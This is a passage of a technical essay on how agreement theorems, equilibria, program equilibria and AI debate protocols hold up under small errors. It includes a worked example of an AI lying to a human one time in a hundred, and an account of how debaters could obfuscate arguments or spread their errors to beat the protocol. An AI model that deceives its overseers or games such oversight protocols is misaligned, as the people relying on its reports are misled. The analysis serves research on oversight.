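Pawlowitsch and colleagues also relax common knowledge itself, using two error terms. Let B be a set of states. Each agent must be able to pick out, from its own information, a set that differs from B by at most a share δ of B's probability. The posteriors must be as stated in all but a share ε of B. If 3δ + 2ε is at most 1, the posteriors then differ by at most

(2δ + ε) / (1 + δ),

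which is about 0.03 when δ and ε are both 0.01. Common *p*-belief can be put in these terms by setting both errors to (1 − *p*)/*p*, and the bound becomes 3(1 − *p*), three times Neeman's. So a loose bound may reflect the way a theorist has described the error and not a real loss of agreement.

Another of their theorems averages over all the states. If each agent can predict the other's posterior with a mean squared error of at most ε, then the mean squared gap between the posteriors is at most 2√(εV), where V is the variance of the quantity they are estimating. For an event with even odds, V is 1/4, so the bound is √ε. If the typical prediction error is 0.01, ε is 0.0001 and the typical gap can be as large as 0.1. If the typical error is 0.0001, the gap can still be as large as 0.01. This bound also goes to zero with the error, but much more slowly than Neeman's.

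The proofs so far assume that each agent's information divides the states into non-overlapping cells. Samet extended Aumann's theorem to agents whose information lacks this structure because they don't know what they don't know.

### Nearly common priors

Go back to the four states, and move 0.01 of agent 2's prior from state 2 to state 1. Its prior is now 0.26, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25, while agent 1 still gives each state 0.25. Each knows the other's prior. The conversation runs as before and rules out states 4 and 3. Agent 1 ends at 0.5, and agent 2 at

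0.26 / (0.26 + 0.24) = 0.52.

The gap of 0.02 is now common knowledge. The agents can repeat 0.5 and 0.52 to each other forever without either learning anything.

The gap is twice the difference in the priors because the agents divide by the probability of what they have jointly learned. In general, if one prior can be turned into the other by moving probability η between states, and the shared evidence M has probability *m* under whichever prior makes it more likely, the final gap is at most η/*m*, which here is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If states 1 and 2 had started with a probability of only 0.01 each, the same shift would have taken all the probability off state 2, leaving agent 2 certain of the event and agent 1 at 0.5.

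For any fixed evidence, the gap goes to zero as η does. But no η above zero keeps the gap small for all evidence, just as no rate of human error was small enough to make Neth's assistant always ask. The risk of a large gap is greatest for agents who have shared a lot of detailed evidence, because a long list of particular facts has a very low prior probability. Large gaps are rare, however. The average final gap over all the states, weighted by either agent's prior, is at most 2η, because each possible M contributes its probability times its gap, and that product is at most the total difference between the priors inside M. In the example, the average gap is 0.01, since the agents agree completely in states 3 and 4.

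Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* uses the agents' posteriors, rather than the priors they started with, to measure how far they are from a common prior. Many priors can lead to the same posteriors. If agent 2 had taken 0.01 from state 4 and spread it evenly over the other three states, its posteriors would have been the same as under the original prior, and the two agents would have fully agreed. Hellman therefore considers every prior that fits each agent's posteriors and finds the closest ones, one per agent. For two agents, the *prior distance* δ is half the sum, over states, of the absolute differences between these two priors. A distance of zero means that the posteriors could have come from a common prior, even if the agents started with different ones.

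Hellman proves that if two posteriors are common knowledge, they differ by at most δ, the distance between the priors. Inside the set of states 1 and 2, the agents' beliefs are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.52, 0.48), so δ is 0.02 and the gap equals the bound. Hellman also states the result in terms of bets. With a common prior, it can't be common knowledge that both sides of a bet expect to gain. With a prior distance of 0.02 and at most $100 at stake for each side, it can't be common knowledge that each expects to gain more than $2. This limit rises with the stakes, but if δ is below a billionth, the two sides may have to risk billions of dollars before it can be common knowledge that each expects to gain more than a few pennies.

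The bound applies to the states that the agents still consider possible together, so it has to be recalculated after they talk. Hellman proves that further information never increases the prior distance, and concludes that it never increases common-knowledge disagreement. In the four-state example, δ is 0.01 for all four states before the conversation and zero afterwards, because a common prior that puts all its weight on state 4 fits both agents' beliefs. Yet agents in state 1 now have a common-knowledge gap of 0.02. This is possible because that prior gives state 1 no probability.

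Another of Hellman's theorems gives a maximum number of times that agents can refine their information before a common prior must exist. This maximum doesn't depend on how far apart their priors were at the start, and in the four-state example it is one. But the theorem has the same limitation, since the common prior may cover only states that the agents have already ruled out.

### When is a common prior typical?

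In *How common are common priors?* (2012), Hellman and Samet fix the agents' information, vary their beliefs, and ask how often those beliefs fit a common prior. The answer depends on whether the information is *tight*, meaning that in some state it is common knowledge that any increase in one agent's knowledge would also increase common knowledge. If the information is tight and there are finitely many states, all possible beliefs fit a common prior. If it isn't tight, the beliefs that fit a common prior are *nowhere dense*, meaning that every region of possible beliefs, however small, contains a smaller region where none fit one.

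The four-state partitions are one of their examples, and they aren't tight. Neither agent can distinguish state 1 from state 2, so each assigns odds between them, and a common prior exists only if the two agents' odds match exactly. Moving 0.01 of probability broke that equality.

Now suppose that agent 2 can also recognise state 1. Only agent 1 has an opinion about the odds of state 1 against state 2, only agent 2 about 2 against 3, and only agent 1 about 3 against 4, so their opinions cannot conflict. For instance, if these odds are 1 to 3, 2 to 1 and 1 to 1, dividing the weights 1, 3, 1.5 and 1.5 by their total of 7 gives a common prior.

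Hellman and Samet show that when two agents have no common knowledge beyond the full list of states, their information is tight exactly when their total number of cells is one more than the number of states. The first arrangement has four cells for four states, and the second has five. Game theorists usually describe each state as a combination of the players' private *types*. Two players with ten types each have 100 states but only 20 cells, and they would need 101 for their information to be tight. Hellman and Samet show that such models are never tight, apart from trivial cases, so a common prior is exceptional in the models where theorists most often assume one.

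*Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* (Lipman, 2003) uses another measure of closeness, by which models are close if their agents have the same beliefs, beliefs about each other's beliefs, and so on up to some finite level. For any finite model whose agents agree on which states are possible but not on how likely they are, and for any number N, there is a finite model with a common prior that matches it up to level N. So no finite series of questions about what the agents believe, and what they believe about each other, could reveal that they lack a common prior. This result is compatible with Hellman and Samet's, though it seems to conflict with it, because they keep the states and cells fixed while Lipman lets them change.

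### Conversations of limited length

Aumann's theorem does not explain how agents come to have common knowledge of their posteriors. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that two agents with a common prior and finite information partitions always reach a common posterior if they keep announcing and revising their beliefs, but that this posterior may differ from the one they would have reached by sharing all their information.

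For example, two agents each see a different one of two fair coins and announce their probability that the coins match. Both say 1/2 whatever they see, so their agreement is common knowledge, though either could settle the question by saying which side they saw. This failure to pool information is knife-edge because it requires the coins to be exactly fair. If each lands heads with probability 0.51, an agent who sees heads says 0.51 and one who sees tails says 0.49, so the first announcement reveals the coin. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such failures have probability zero, and that otherwise a single step of their process leads the agents to the answer they would get by pooling their information.

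The result needs very precise announcements, however. Agents who round to one decimal place would say 0.5 for both faces of the slightly biased coin. The result holds for almost all priors, but for priors close to the exceptional ones, a little rounding or noise makes it fail.

A long disagreement doesn't prove that anyone is irrational. *Rational Dialogues* (2023) showed that any finite conversation, however crazy it sounds, is a rational dialogue in some context. A theorem about the length of a conversation therefore has to allow for improbable cases. A Bayesian agent's estimate of an event's probability is always the average of the estimates it might hold later. The expected squared changes in the estimate therefore add up to no more than the variance of the event, which is at most 1/4. On average, then, an agent can change its estimate by 0.1 or more at most 25 times, however much information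 there is.

Aaronson (2005) turned this kind of argument into a bound on communication. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, states it for N agents who want every pair to agree within ε, with a failure probability of at most δ for each pair. They need at most on the order of

N*g*² / (δε)²

messages, where *g* is the largest number of links that a message has to cross. For two directly connected agents with ε and δ of 0.1, this is about 20,000 times a constant. The number of states doesn't appear, so the agents can have any amount of private information. Very long disagreements remain possible, but the common prior gives them a low probability.

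### Agreement between people and AI systems

Nayebi treats alignment as a problem of reaching approximate agreement without a common prior. There are N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives, each of which gives every state a score between 0 and 1. The agents succeed if, for every objective and every pair of agents, the pair's expected scores are within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ. The agents share the objectives, so they can disagree only about which state is true. To represent a disagreement about values, a modeller would have to make the right values part of the state.

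In the basic model the agents are fully rational, have unlimited computing power, and know how each other's information is structured. Nayebi proves that even then, some cases require at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits, whatever protocol the agents use. Going from one objective to a hundred multiplies this by a hundred. He concludes that developers can't encode all human values and will have to settle on a small list. The bound concerns worst cases, so it leaves open how much communication a typical case would need.

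A second lower bound shows how much different priors can cost. Here no single bit may change the likelihoods by more than a constant factor, the information is tight, and the agents first construct a common prior. The minimum then becomes

M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)),

where D is the number of states and ν is Hellman's distance without the division by the number of agents. With a million states and ν of 0.01, the first term in the brackets is 10,000, while the second is about 7 for an accuracy of 0.01. If constants are ignored, the difference in priors stops dominating the cost only when ν is below about seven in a million. The cost falls smoothly to that of a common prior as ν goes to zero, but the number of states determines how small ν has to be.

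Nayebi also gives a protocol that is meant to reach agreement for any priors, using at most on the order of

M × N² × D + M³ × N⁷ / (ε²δ²)

messages. In the first stage, the agents exchange estimates until their beliefs fit a common prior. This stage relies on Hellman's theorem about refining information. In the second, they adopt that prior and follow Aaronson's procedure. With one objective, two agents, and ε and δ of 0.1, the second term is 1.28 million. The first is four times the number of states, which could be far larger in a realistic task.

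The first stage depends on a lemma that, as long as the agents disagree, one of them must learn something new within a limited number of messages. The lemma holds with a common prior, but the four-state example seems to be a counterexample without one. Agents in state 1 with slightly different priors announce 0.5 and 0.52 forever, and neither learns anything from the other, so they never agree if ε is below 0.02. The only common priors that fit their beliefs give state 1 zero probability, so adopting one wouldn't help them. The upper bound therefore appears to need a further premise, perhaps that the agents are willing to replace their own priors with a new one that covers all the states.

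Nayebi's guarantees weaken further when agents have limited computing power and learn from samples. In a large state space, they will rarely sample the uncommon states where losses are high, so he recommends that overseers concentrate on safety-critical cases. According to his comparison of earlier work, the tractable agreement protocols of Collina and colleagues (2025) also don't need a common prior and work for agents with limited computing power. He classifies them as handling a single objective and having no guarantee when messages are noisy.

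All these protocols assume honest announcements, and a small departure from honesty can occasionally cause a large disagreement. In the original four-state example, let agent 1 be a human and agent 2 an AI, with a common prior. Suppose that in state 4, where the AI knows that the event has occurred, it says 1/3 instead of 1 one time in a hundred, and that the human knows this. In state 1, both still end at 1/2. But if the AI lies in state 4, the human's posterior falls to about 0.01 while the AI's is 1, so the human is almost certain that the event has not occurred when the AI knows that it has. This happens with a probability of only 0.0025, so the average gap between their posteriors barely changes.

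## Do equilibrium results need exact payoffs, exact knowledge or exact copies?

Agents who agree about the facts still have to predict what the others will do. Theorists usually predict this by looking for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player would gain by changing only their own strategy. Whether a set of strategies is an equilibrium depends on the payoffs and on what the players know about each other. If the players are programs, it can also depend on how closely their code matches.

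### Strict and mixed equilibria

Suppose two players decide independently whether to attack. Each player's payoffs are

| | Other attacks | Other refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 4 | −6 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

Mutual attack and mutual restraint are both *strict* equilibria, meaning that each player would do worse by switching alone. Mutual attack remains an equilibrium as long as every payoff is off by less than 2, and mutual restraint as long as every payoff is off by less than 3, so both are structurally stable.

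The game also has a *mixed* equilibrium, in which the players choose at random. If the other player attacks with probability 0.6, attacking is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 0, the same as refraining, so each player is indifferent and can also attack with probability 0.6. The claim that 0.6 is an equilibrium is knife-edge. If a joint attack is really worth 4.1 and the other player still attacks with probability 0.6, attacking is worth 0.06 and the player should always attack. But the new game has a mixed equilibrium nearby, at about 0.594, so a small change in the payoff moves the equilibrium probability only slightly. Oddly, players attack less often when a joint attack is worth more, because each player's probability has to keep the *other* player indifferent.

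It is also unclear why an indifferent player would choose exactly the probability that keeps the other indifferent. Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, answered that real payoffs contain small private disturbances. Suppose each player gets an extra payoff for attacking that only they can see, equally likely to be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. If the other player attacks with probability 0.602, attacking is worth about 0.02 plus the extra payoff. The player therefore attacks whenever the extra payoff is above about −0.02, which happens 60.2% of the time. Neither player randomises, and they are almost never indifferent, but each looks random to the other. As the disturbances shrink to zero, the probability of attacking approaches 0.6. Game Theory 101's *The Purification Theorem* states the general result that almost all mixed equilibria are limits of this kind.

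*Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies* (1983) shows that, under fairly weak conditions on what the players observe, a player can replace any mixed strategy with a pure one with little effect on anyone's expected payoff. In *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, Bhaskar and Stinchcombe (2024) add random shocks to the payoffs of games with several moves and use them to choose among equilibria.

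Harsanyi's argument explains how a mixed equilibrium can exist without coin tosses, but not why players would arrive at it. If one player expects the other to attack with probability 0.61 instead of 0.6, attacking is worth 0.1, so that player will certainly attack. In this game, a small error about the other player's behaviour pushes both towards one of the strict equilibria.

### Approximate equilibria

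In an *approximate equilibrium* with tolerance ε, no player can gain more than ε by switching strategy while the others keep theirs. If a modeller gets every payoff right to within *e*, any exact equilibrium of the model is an approximate equilibrium of the real game with tolerance 2*e*, because the model can overstate the payoff from staying by *e* and understate the payoff from switching by *e*. Small payoff errors therefore leave players with at most a small gain from switching.

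Predictions about what players do may need exact payoffs. Suppose each of two players can give the other 10 at a cost of 0.01 to themselves. If a modeller rounds the cost to zero, mutual giving is an equilibrium, worth 10 to each player. At the true cost, each player does better by not giving, whatever the other does, so the only exact equilibrium is that nobody gives and both get 0. Mutual giving is still an approximate equilibrium, because neither player can gain more than 0.01 by switching, but both players do the opposite in the exact equilibrium.

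A lower tolerance would exclude it. A player who gives with probability *s* could gain 0.01*s* by stopping, so at a tolerance of 0.001 nobody gives with probability above 0.1. In any one finite game, a small enough tolerance keeps approximate equilibria close to exact ones, but no single positive tolerance is small enough for every game.

### The electronic mail game

So far, both players have known the payoffs and known that the other knew them. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows what can happen when the payoffs are only almost common knowledge. Let a joint attack be worth *v* to each player and a lone attack be worth *v* − 10 to the attacker. The game above has *v* = 4.

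Suppose *v* is equally likely to be 4 or −4, and only player 1 learns which. If it is 4, player 1's computer sends a message to player 2's computer. Each computer automatically replies to every message it receives, and each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer has sent and decides whether to attack.

- If *v* is −4, player 1 refrains, since attacking loses at least 4.
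- If player 2 has received nothing, *v* is −4 with a probability of about 99%, so player 2 refrains.
- If player 1 knows that *v* is 4 but has received no reply, either the message or the reply got lost. The message is slightly more likely to be the one, with a probability of 50.25%, because a reply can get lost only if the message arrived. If the message got lost, player 2 refrains. Attacking is therefore worth at most 0.4975 × 4 − 0.5025 × 6, or about −1.03, and player 1 refrains.
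- If player 2 has received one message but no answer to the reply, the same calculation applies, and player 2 refrains.

This continues without end, so neither player attacks even after a hundred messages, when both know that *v* is 4, know that the other knows it, and so on through many levels. If it were common knowledge that *v* is 4, attacking together would be an equilibrium. Making the network more reliable doesn't help. A player needs to be at least 60% sure that the other will attack before attacking, but for any loss rate above zero, the chance that the player's last message failed to arrive is more than a half. *Faulty Communication* finds that the same conclusion holds with more realistic timing of messages and with more than two players.

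However, players who accept a small loss can coordinate. Suppose both attack whenever they know that *v* is 4. The only situation in which either has a reason to change is when player 1 has sent a message and received no reply. Attacking then loses 1.03 on average, but this happens only about 1% of the time, so player 1 could gain only about 0.01 overall by refraining. The plan earns each player nearly 2, while the exact equilibrium earns nothing. Judged before anyone sends a message, the plan is an approximate equilibrium with a tolerance of about 0.01. For it to be an *interim* approximate equilibrium, where the tolerance must hold in every situation a player might be in, the tolerance would have to be above 1.

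### Small doubts about the payoffs

In the electronic mail game, *v* had an even chance of being −4, which is a large doubt. *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information* (Kajii and Morris, 1995) considers small doubts. It calls an equilibrium robust if every nearby game has an equilibrium that leads to nearly the same behaviour on average. A nearby game is one where, with high probability, all players know that their payoffs are the stated ones.

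The joint attack fails this test. Suppose player 2's payoffs are always the stated ones, but there is a 1% chance that player 1 hates attacking and will never do it. Otherwise player 1's computer sends a message, and the exchange goes on as before. If player 2 receives nothing, the chance that player 1 hates attacking is 50.25%, so player 2 refrains. Player 1 therefore refrains if no reply arrives, which makes player 2 refrain after receiving only one message, and so on for any number of messages. Kajii and Morris call this an "infection argument". Nobody attacks, even though there is a 99% chance that the payoffs are the stated ones. The same thing happens if the chance that player 1 hates attacking and the chance that a message is lost are both one in a million.

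A player should refrain if the other refrains with a probability of at least 0.4, but should attack only if the other attacks with a probability of at least 0.6. Kajii and Morris prove that an equilibrium is robust if these minimum probabilities, added across the players, come to less than 1. The sum is 0.8 for joint restraint, which is therefore robust, and 1.2 for joint attack.

Their proof also gives the size of the error. If each player needs a probability of *p* and the stated payoffs hold with probability 1 − ε, then some equilibrium has both players refraining with a probability of at least

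1 − ε(1 − *p*)/(1 − 2*p*).

With *p* = 0.4, the fraction equals 3, so a 1% doubt about the payoffs changes the outcome at most 3% of the time. If a joint attack were worth 4.9 instead of 4, *p* would be 0.49 and the fraction would be 25.5. At 5 there is no bound, because the two equilibria are equally risky.

Kajii and Morris show that almost every game with two players and two actions each has exactly one robust equilibrium. If the game has only a mixed equilibrium, that equilibrium is robust, but only in the average frequencies of play. In their version of matching pennies, in which one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, each player chooses heads or tails for certain in every situation, but all four combinations come up about a quarter of the time.

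Larger games may have no robust equilibrium. In one three-player example, each player chooses heads, tails or a safe option worth 1/4. Player 1 wants to differ from player 3, player 3 from player 2, and player 2 from player 1. Differing is worth 1, matching is worth −1, and choosing heads or tails against someone who plays safe is worth 0. In the only equilibrium, all three play safe, and this equilibrium is strict but not robust.

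Suppose there is a tiny chance that some players insist on heads or tails. A player who thinks it at least two-thirds likely that their opponent will choose heads expects at least 1/3 from tails, more than the 1/4 from playing safe. Kajii and Morris construct private information under which every player is always in this position, because the previous player in the chain is. As a result, nobody ever plays safe, however small the initial chance. Each player's best choice beats the next best by at least 1/12, so the same happens in every game with similar enough payoffs, which makes the failure of robustness structurally stable.

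These failures depend on unlimited chains of linked beliefs. Kajii and Morris show that every strict equilibrium is robust if the number of possible situations is limited or if the players' signals about the payoffs are independent.

### Why no finer prediction is robust

Some theorists predict only that players choose *rationalizable* actions, which is a weaker prediction than equilibrium. An action is rationalizable if it survives repeated deletion of every action that is not a best response to any belief about the other players' remaining actions. In the attack game with *v* = 4, both actions are rationalizable. Theorists who want a sharper prediction add a further principle, such as that players choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone.

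Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, show that no such principle is safe if the modeller is slightly wrong about the players' beliefs. They use two versions of the electronic mail game in which half of all messages get lost. In the first, the alternative to *v* = 4 is −4, and nobody ever attacks. In the second, the alternative is 12, so even a lone attack pays 2. A player 2 who receives nothing thinks it two-thirds likely that *v* is 12 and that player 1 is attacking, which makes attacking worth at least 6. A player 1 who knows that *v* is 4 but has received no reply thinks it two-thirds likely that player 2 received nothing and will therefore attack. Attacking is then worth at least ⅔ × 4 − ⅓ × 6, or about 0.67. The same reasoning applies after each further message, so everyone attacks.

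A player who has seen a hundred messages in one version and a player who has seen a hundred in the other both know that *v* is 4, and what they know about their opponents' knowledge is the same through about a hundred levels. Yet one player's only rationalizable action is to attack, and the other's is to refrain.

The theorem extends this to every game with finitely many players and actions in which each action is dominant (the best choice whatever the others do) under some possible payoffs. For any rationalizable action in a model with finitely many possible beliefs, and any number *k*, an arbitrarily small change to the first *k* levels of a player's beliefs, together with suitable changes at higher levels, can make that action the player's only rationalizable one. The proof builds outwards from players for whom an action is dominant. Suppose attacking is player 1's only best response to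 a 70% chance that player 2 attacks. Now suppose player 1 instead sees a 70% chance that player 2 is convinced that *v* is 12, and a 30% chance that player 2 is convinced that *v* is −4. Attacking is then player 1's only rationalizable action, although player 1 still believes that *v* is 4. Only player 1's beliefs about player 2's beliefs have changed, and repeating the replacement moves the change up a level each time.

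A prediction is therefore robust to all small changes in beliefs only if it is true of every rationalizable strategy, so the added principle yields no further robust predictions. Weinstein and Yildiz call the cases with several rationalizable actions "knife-edge" because the cases with only one rationalizable action form an open and dense set. They warn that this topological sense of "generic" doesn't imply that the knife-edge cases are rare.

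### Which beliefs are close?

Kajii and Morris reach different conclusions from Weinstein and Yildiz about similar games because they measure closeness differently. In the version of the electronic mail game where everyone attacks, *v* is 4 with a prior probability of only a half. By Kajii and Morris's standard, that is far from a game where *v* is certainly 4. Weinstein and Yildiz look only at a player's beliefs after the messages, and a player who has seen many messages has nearly the same beliefs as a player in the game where *v* is certainly 4. The table shows which equilibria of the attack game survive under each measure.

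| What the nearby game shares with the original | Joint attack | Joint restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same payoffs, which everyone knows | survives | survives |
| Very probably, near-common knowledge of the payoffs (common *p*-belief, with *p* near 1) | survives | survives |
| Very probably, the same payoffs | fails | survives |
| The same beliefs up to some finite level | fails | fails |

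Weinstein and Yildiz defend their measure by arguing that a modeller can observe only finitely many levels of belief, and that players often have no earlier stage at which they shared a prior. They agree that Kajii and Morris's measure suits cases where such a stage existed. Theorists can also define closeness by its effects on equilibria. Kajii and Morris (1998), in *Payoff continuity in incomplete information games*, count two probability distributions as strategically close if every equilibrium under one corresponds to an approximate equilibrium with similar payoffs under the other. Equilibria then survive small changes almost by definition, and the hard part is checking whether two real situations are close.

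Penta (2013) objects that Weinstein and Yildiz in effect drop all common knowledge assumptions about payoffs, which is an unnecessarily demanding test in many settings. In an auction, for instance, everyone may know that nobody wants to pay more than necessary. Penta extends the analysis to cases where the modeller keeps some of these assumptions. But in *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, Weinstein and Yildiz find that small changes in beliefs can select almost any reasonable payoff in repeated games, even if the players believe that the payoffs of the repeated game are common knowledge.

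### Programs that read each other's code

Programs can read each other's code before acting, which is better than exchanging messages. The standard test is a single round of the *prisoner's dilemma*. If both players cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting always gives a player 1 more than cooperating, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

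Now suppose each player submits a program that reads the other program and then chooses. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player can do better by submitting a different one. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2022), four works going back to 1984 describe the same cooperative solution, a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so the equilibrium holds as long as every payoff is off by less than 0.5.

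A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself has no margin for differences in the text. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, calls it "highly fragile", because the two programs defect if a comment differs, although comments don't affect what a program does. If two teams wrote the program independently, their versions would almost certainly fail to cooperate. Text can't change by an arbitrarily small amount, but the smallest possible change, one character, is enough to make the programs defect.

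### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. Its FairBot cooperates if it can prove, in a fixed formal system, that its opponent will cooperate, and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each does so only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from *Löb's theorem*, which states that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P.

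*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out the steps. Let P be the claim that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.

- If P is provable, FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes P true.
- The system can prove this, because it follows from FairBot's code.
- By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
- FairBot therefore finds a proof of P and cooperates.

The argument depends on what the code does, not on how it is written, so differently written FairBots also cooperate with each other. If the formal system proves only truths, FairBot cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it, so nobody can exploit it. A player who faces FairBot therefore gets at most 2, and gets it by cooperating.

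The original FairBot can't run on a real computer, because it may have to search through infinitely many proofs before it defects. Critch limits the length of the proofs it searches and proves a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs. Two such programs cooperate if both limits are above some threshold, even if the limits differ. Small changes to the limits therefore don't break cooperation if both stay above the threshold. But each program still needs a proof that the other will cooperate. If a faulty component made a program defect one time in a million, no such proof could exist, and FairBot would always defect against it.

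### Cooperation by simulation

Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) proposes a program that doesn't rely on proofs. With a small probability ε, it cooperates outright. Otherwise it simulates its opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates outright, which takes 20 runs on average if ε is 0.05. Each earlier run then copies that cooperation, so both programs always cooperate.

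Suppose instead that the opponent cooperates with probability *q*. With ε at 0.05, the opponent's expected payoff is 1.1 + 0.9*q*, which is highest when it always cooperates. In general it is

1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*q*,

so cooperating is best for any ε below 0.5.

The simulating program also copes with slips. If every run has a probability *s* of defecting by mistake, the programs fail to cooperate with a probability of

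*s* / (*s* + ε − *s*ε).

With ε at 0.05, that is about 2% for one slip in a thousand and 17% for one in a hundred. The result weakens gradually, although long chains of simulation multiply a small error. Raising ε to 0.2 cuts the 17% to about 5%, but an opponent that always defects then earns 1.4 instead of 1.1.

Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that this program and the proof-based FairBot also cooperate with each other, so two designers needn't choose the same method. However, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) finds that without a shared source of randomness, programs that simulate each other can't reach every outcome that programs that compare texts can.

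### Cooperation by similarity

Oesterheld and colleagues study programs that receive only a number measuring how different they are from each other, not each other's code. A program might cooperate whenever that number is below a threshold, so a changed comment or a slightly different neural network need not prevent cooperation. They prove that this number allows the same cooperative outcomes as reading the full code. In their experiments, however, agents that repeatedly learned the best response to each other didn't arrive at cooperation. The agents learned to cooperate only after initial training to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against others.

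*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) models similarity as a number *b* between 0 and 1. A player considering a change of strategy gives weight *b* to the other player making the same change and weight 1 − *b* to the other player not changing. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises it by 2 if the other player also cooperates, so it is worth 2*b* − 1. Mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium if *b* is above 0.5, and mutual defection is the only one if *b* is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, every mixture is an equilibrium. If *b* is 0.7, mutual cooperation would remain the only equilibrium despite an error of up to 0.2 in *b*. The players' reasoning is disputable, however, because a player who changes strategy may not cause the other to change.

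### Debate without fragile arguments

Some developers oversee AIs by training them in a game whose equilibrium is meant to be honest behaviour. In *AI debate*, one AI answers a question that is too hard for people to check and another AI disputes the answer. The debaters break the question into smaller and smaller claims until they reach one that a person can judge.

This process has a weakness called the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater splits the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Both debaters can quickly test whether the number is prime, so they know that one of these claims is false, but neither can tell which without factoring the number.

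*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate. The prover, Alice, answers the question and breaks her argument into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only assigns probabilities to them. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. In the next round she breaks that subclaim down, and she earns a reward if Bob's new probabilities contradict his old one in the direction she named. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities. If one of 12 ranges contains a factor and nobody can tell which, Bob can give each range a 1/12 chance of containing it. Alice can't reliably find an error in those probabilities, so she gains little from the obfuscation.

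The same defence could defeat a true argument. Suppose Alice's conclusion is correct and depends on 12 true subclaims. Bob can insist that the conclusion is false because exactly one subclaim is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one. His probabilities are consistent, and each is off by only 1/12. Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such cases with a *stability* assumption. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, giving each subclaim at most an ε chance of a wrong answer changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε.

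Their example is the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. Overturning the majority would require a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the positive ones, to be wrong. If critics picked that quarter at random, each positive study would have a 1/4 chance of being wrong and the conclusion would certainly change, so ρ is 4. The argument that needs all 12 of its subclaims has a ρ of 12, the highest possible with 12 subclaims, since the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 12ε. Every finite argument is therefore stable for some ρ, and the practical question is how large ρ is.

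The size matters because the protocol multiplies the stakes by ρ in every round. In a debate that breaks the question down *d* times, an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(*d* + 1), and training needs on the order of ρ^*d* debates to get a useful signal. For three levels, that is 64 debates if ρ is 4 and 1,728 if ρ is 12, ignoring constants. The computation Bob needs also grows more than eightfold with each additional subclaim per round, so arguments can split into only a few parts each round.

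Suppose the designers set ρ to 4, but Alice's true conclusion depends on three levels of 12 subclaims that all have to be true. If Bob is honest, she earns 1/256, or about 0.0039. But Bob can claim that the conclusion is certainly false and spread his error across the subclaims, so that each one is off by 1/12 at the first level, 1/144 at the second and 1/1,728 at the third. Only the human judgement at the end exposes him, and Alice earns 1/1,728, or about 0.0006. Under the protocol's guarantee, that payoff can't be distinguished from that of a prover who is right about 15% of the time.

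Without stability, the protocol loses *completeness*, the guarantee that an honest prover with a correct answer will win. It keeps *soundness*, the guarantee that a prover who gives wrong answers can't on average earn as much as an honest one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, since the protocol rejects some true answers but doesn't reward false ones. Alice needs only one stable way to make her argument, and training should lead her to prefer it. The guarantees hold only on average over many questions, so a wrong answer can still win a particular debate.

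Their theorem about training allows for an approximate equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy, Bob responds to it, and each comes within α of their best payoff. Alice then answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε if α is below ε/ρ^(*d* + 1). When payoffs range from −1 to 1, ρ is 4 and there are three levels (*d* = 3), 95% accuracy requires α to be below about 0.00004. The prover must also have stable arguments that it knows to be correct for all but about 0.004% of questions. If ρ is 12, both limits are 81 times smaller.

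An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. That definition limited how much each subclaim's probability given the other subclaims could change, whereas the corrected version limits changes in each subclaim's overall probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate needs a stability condition at all. They suggest that designers might have a computer check formal proofs of claims that need precision, such as mathematical ones, and use debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

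## Does a small error in the learned reward mean a small loss?

Debate rewards an AI according to human judgements of particular claims. More often, developers train a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts how highly people would rate an output, and then train the AI to score well on it. A policy's *regret* is how much less true reward it earns than the best available policy. Developers can only maximise a learned approximation of the true reward, and whether a small error in that approximation guarantees low regret depends on how they measure the error.

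### Small everywhere or small on average

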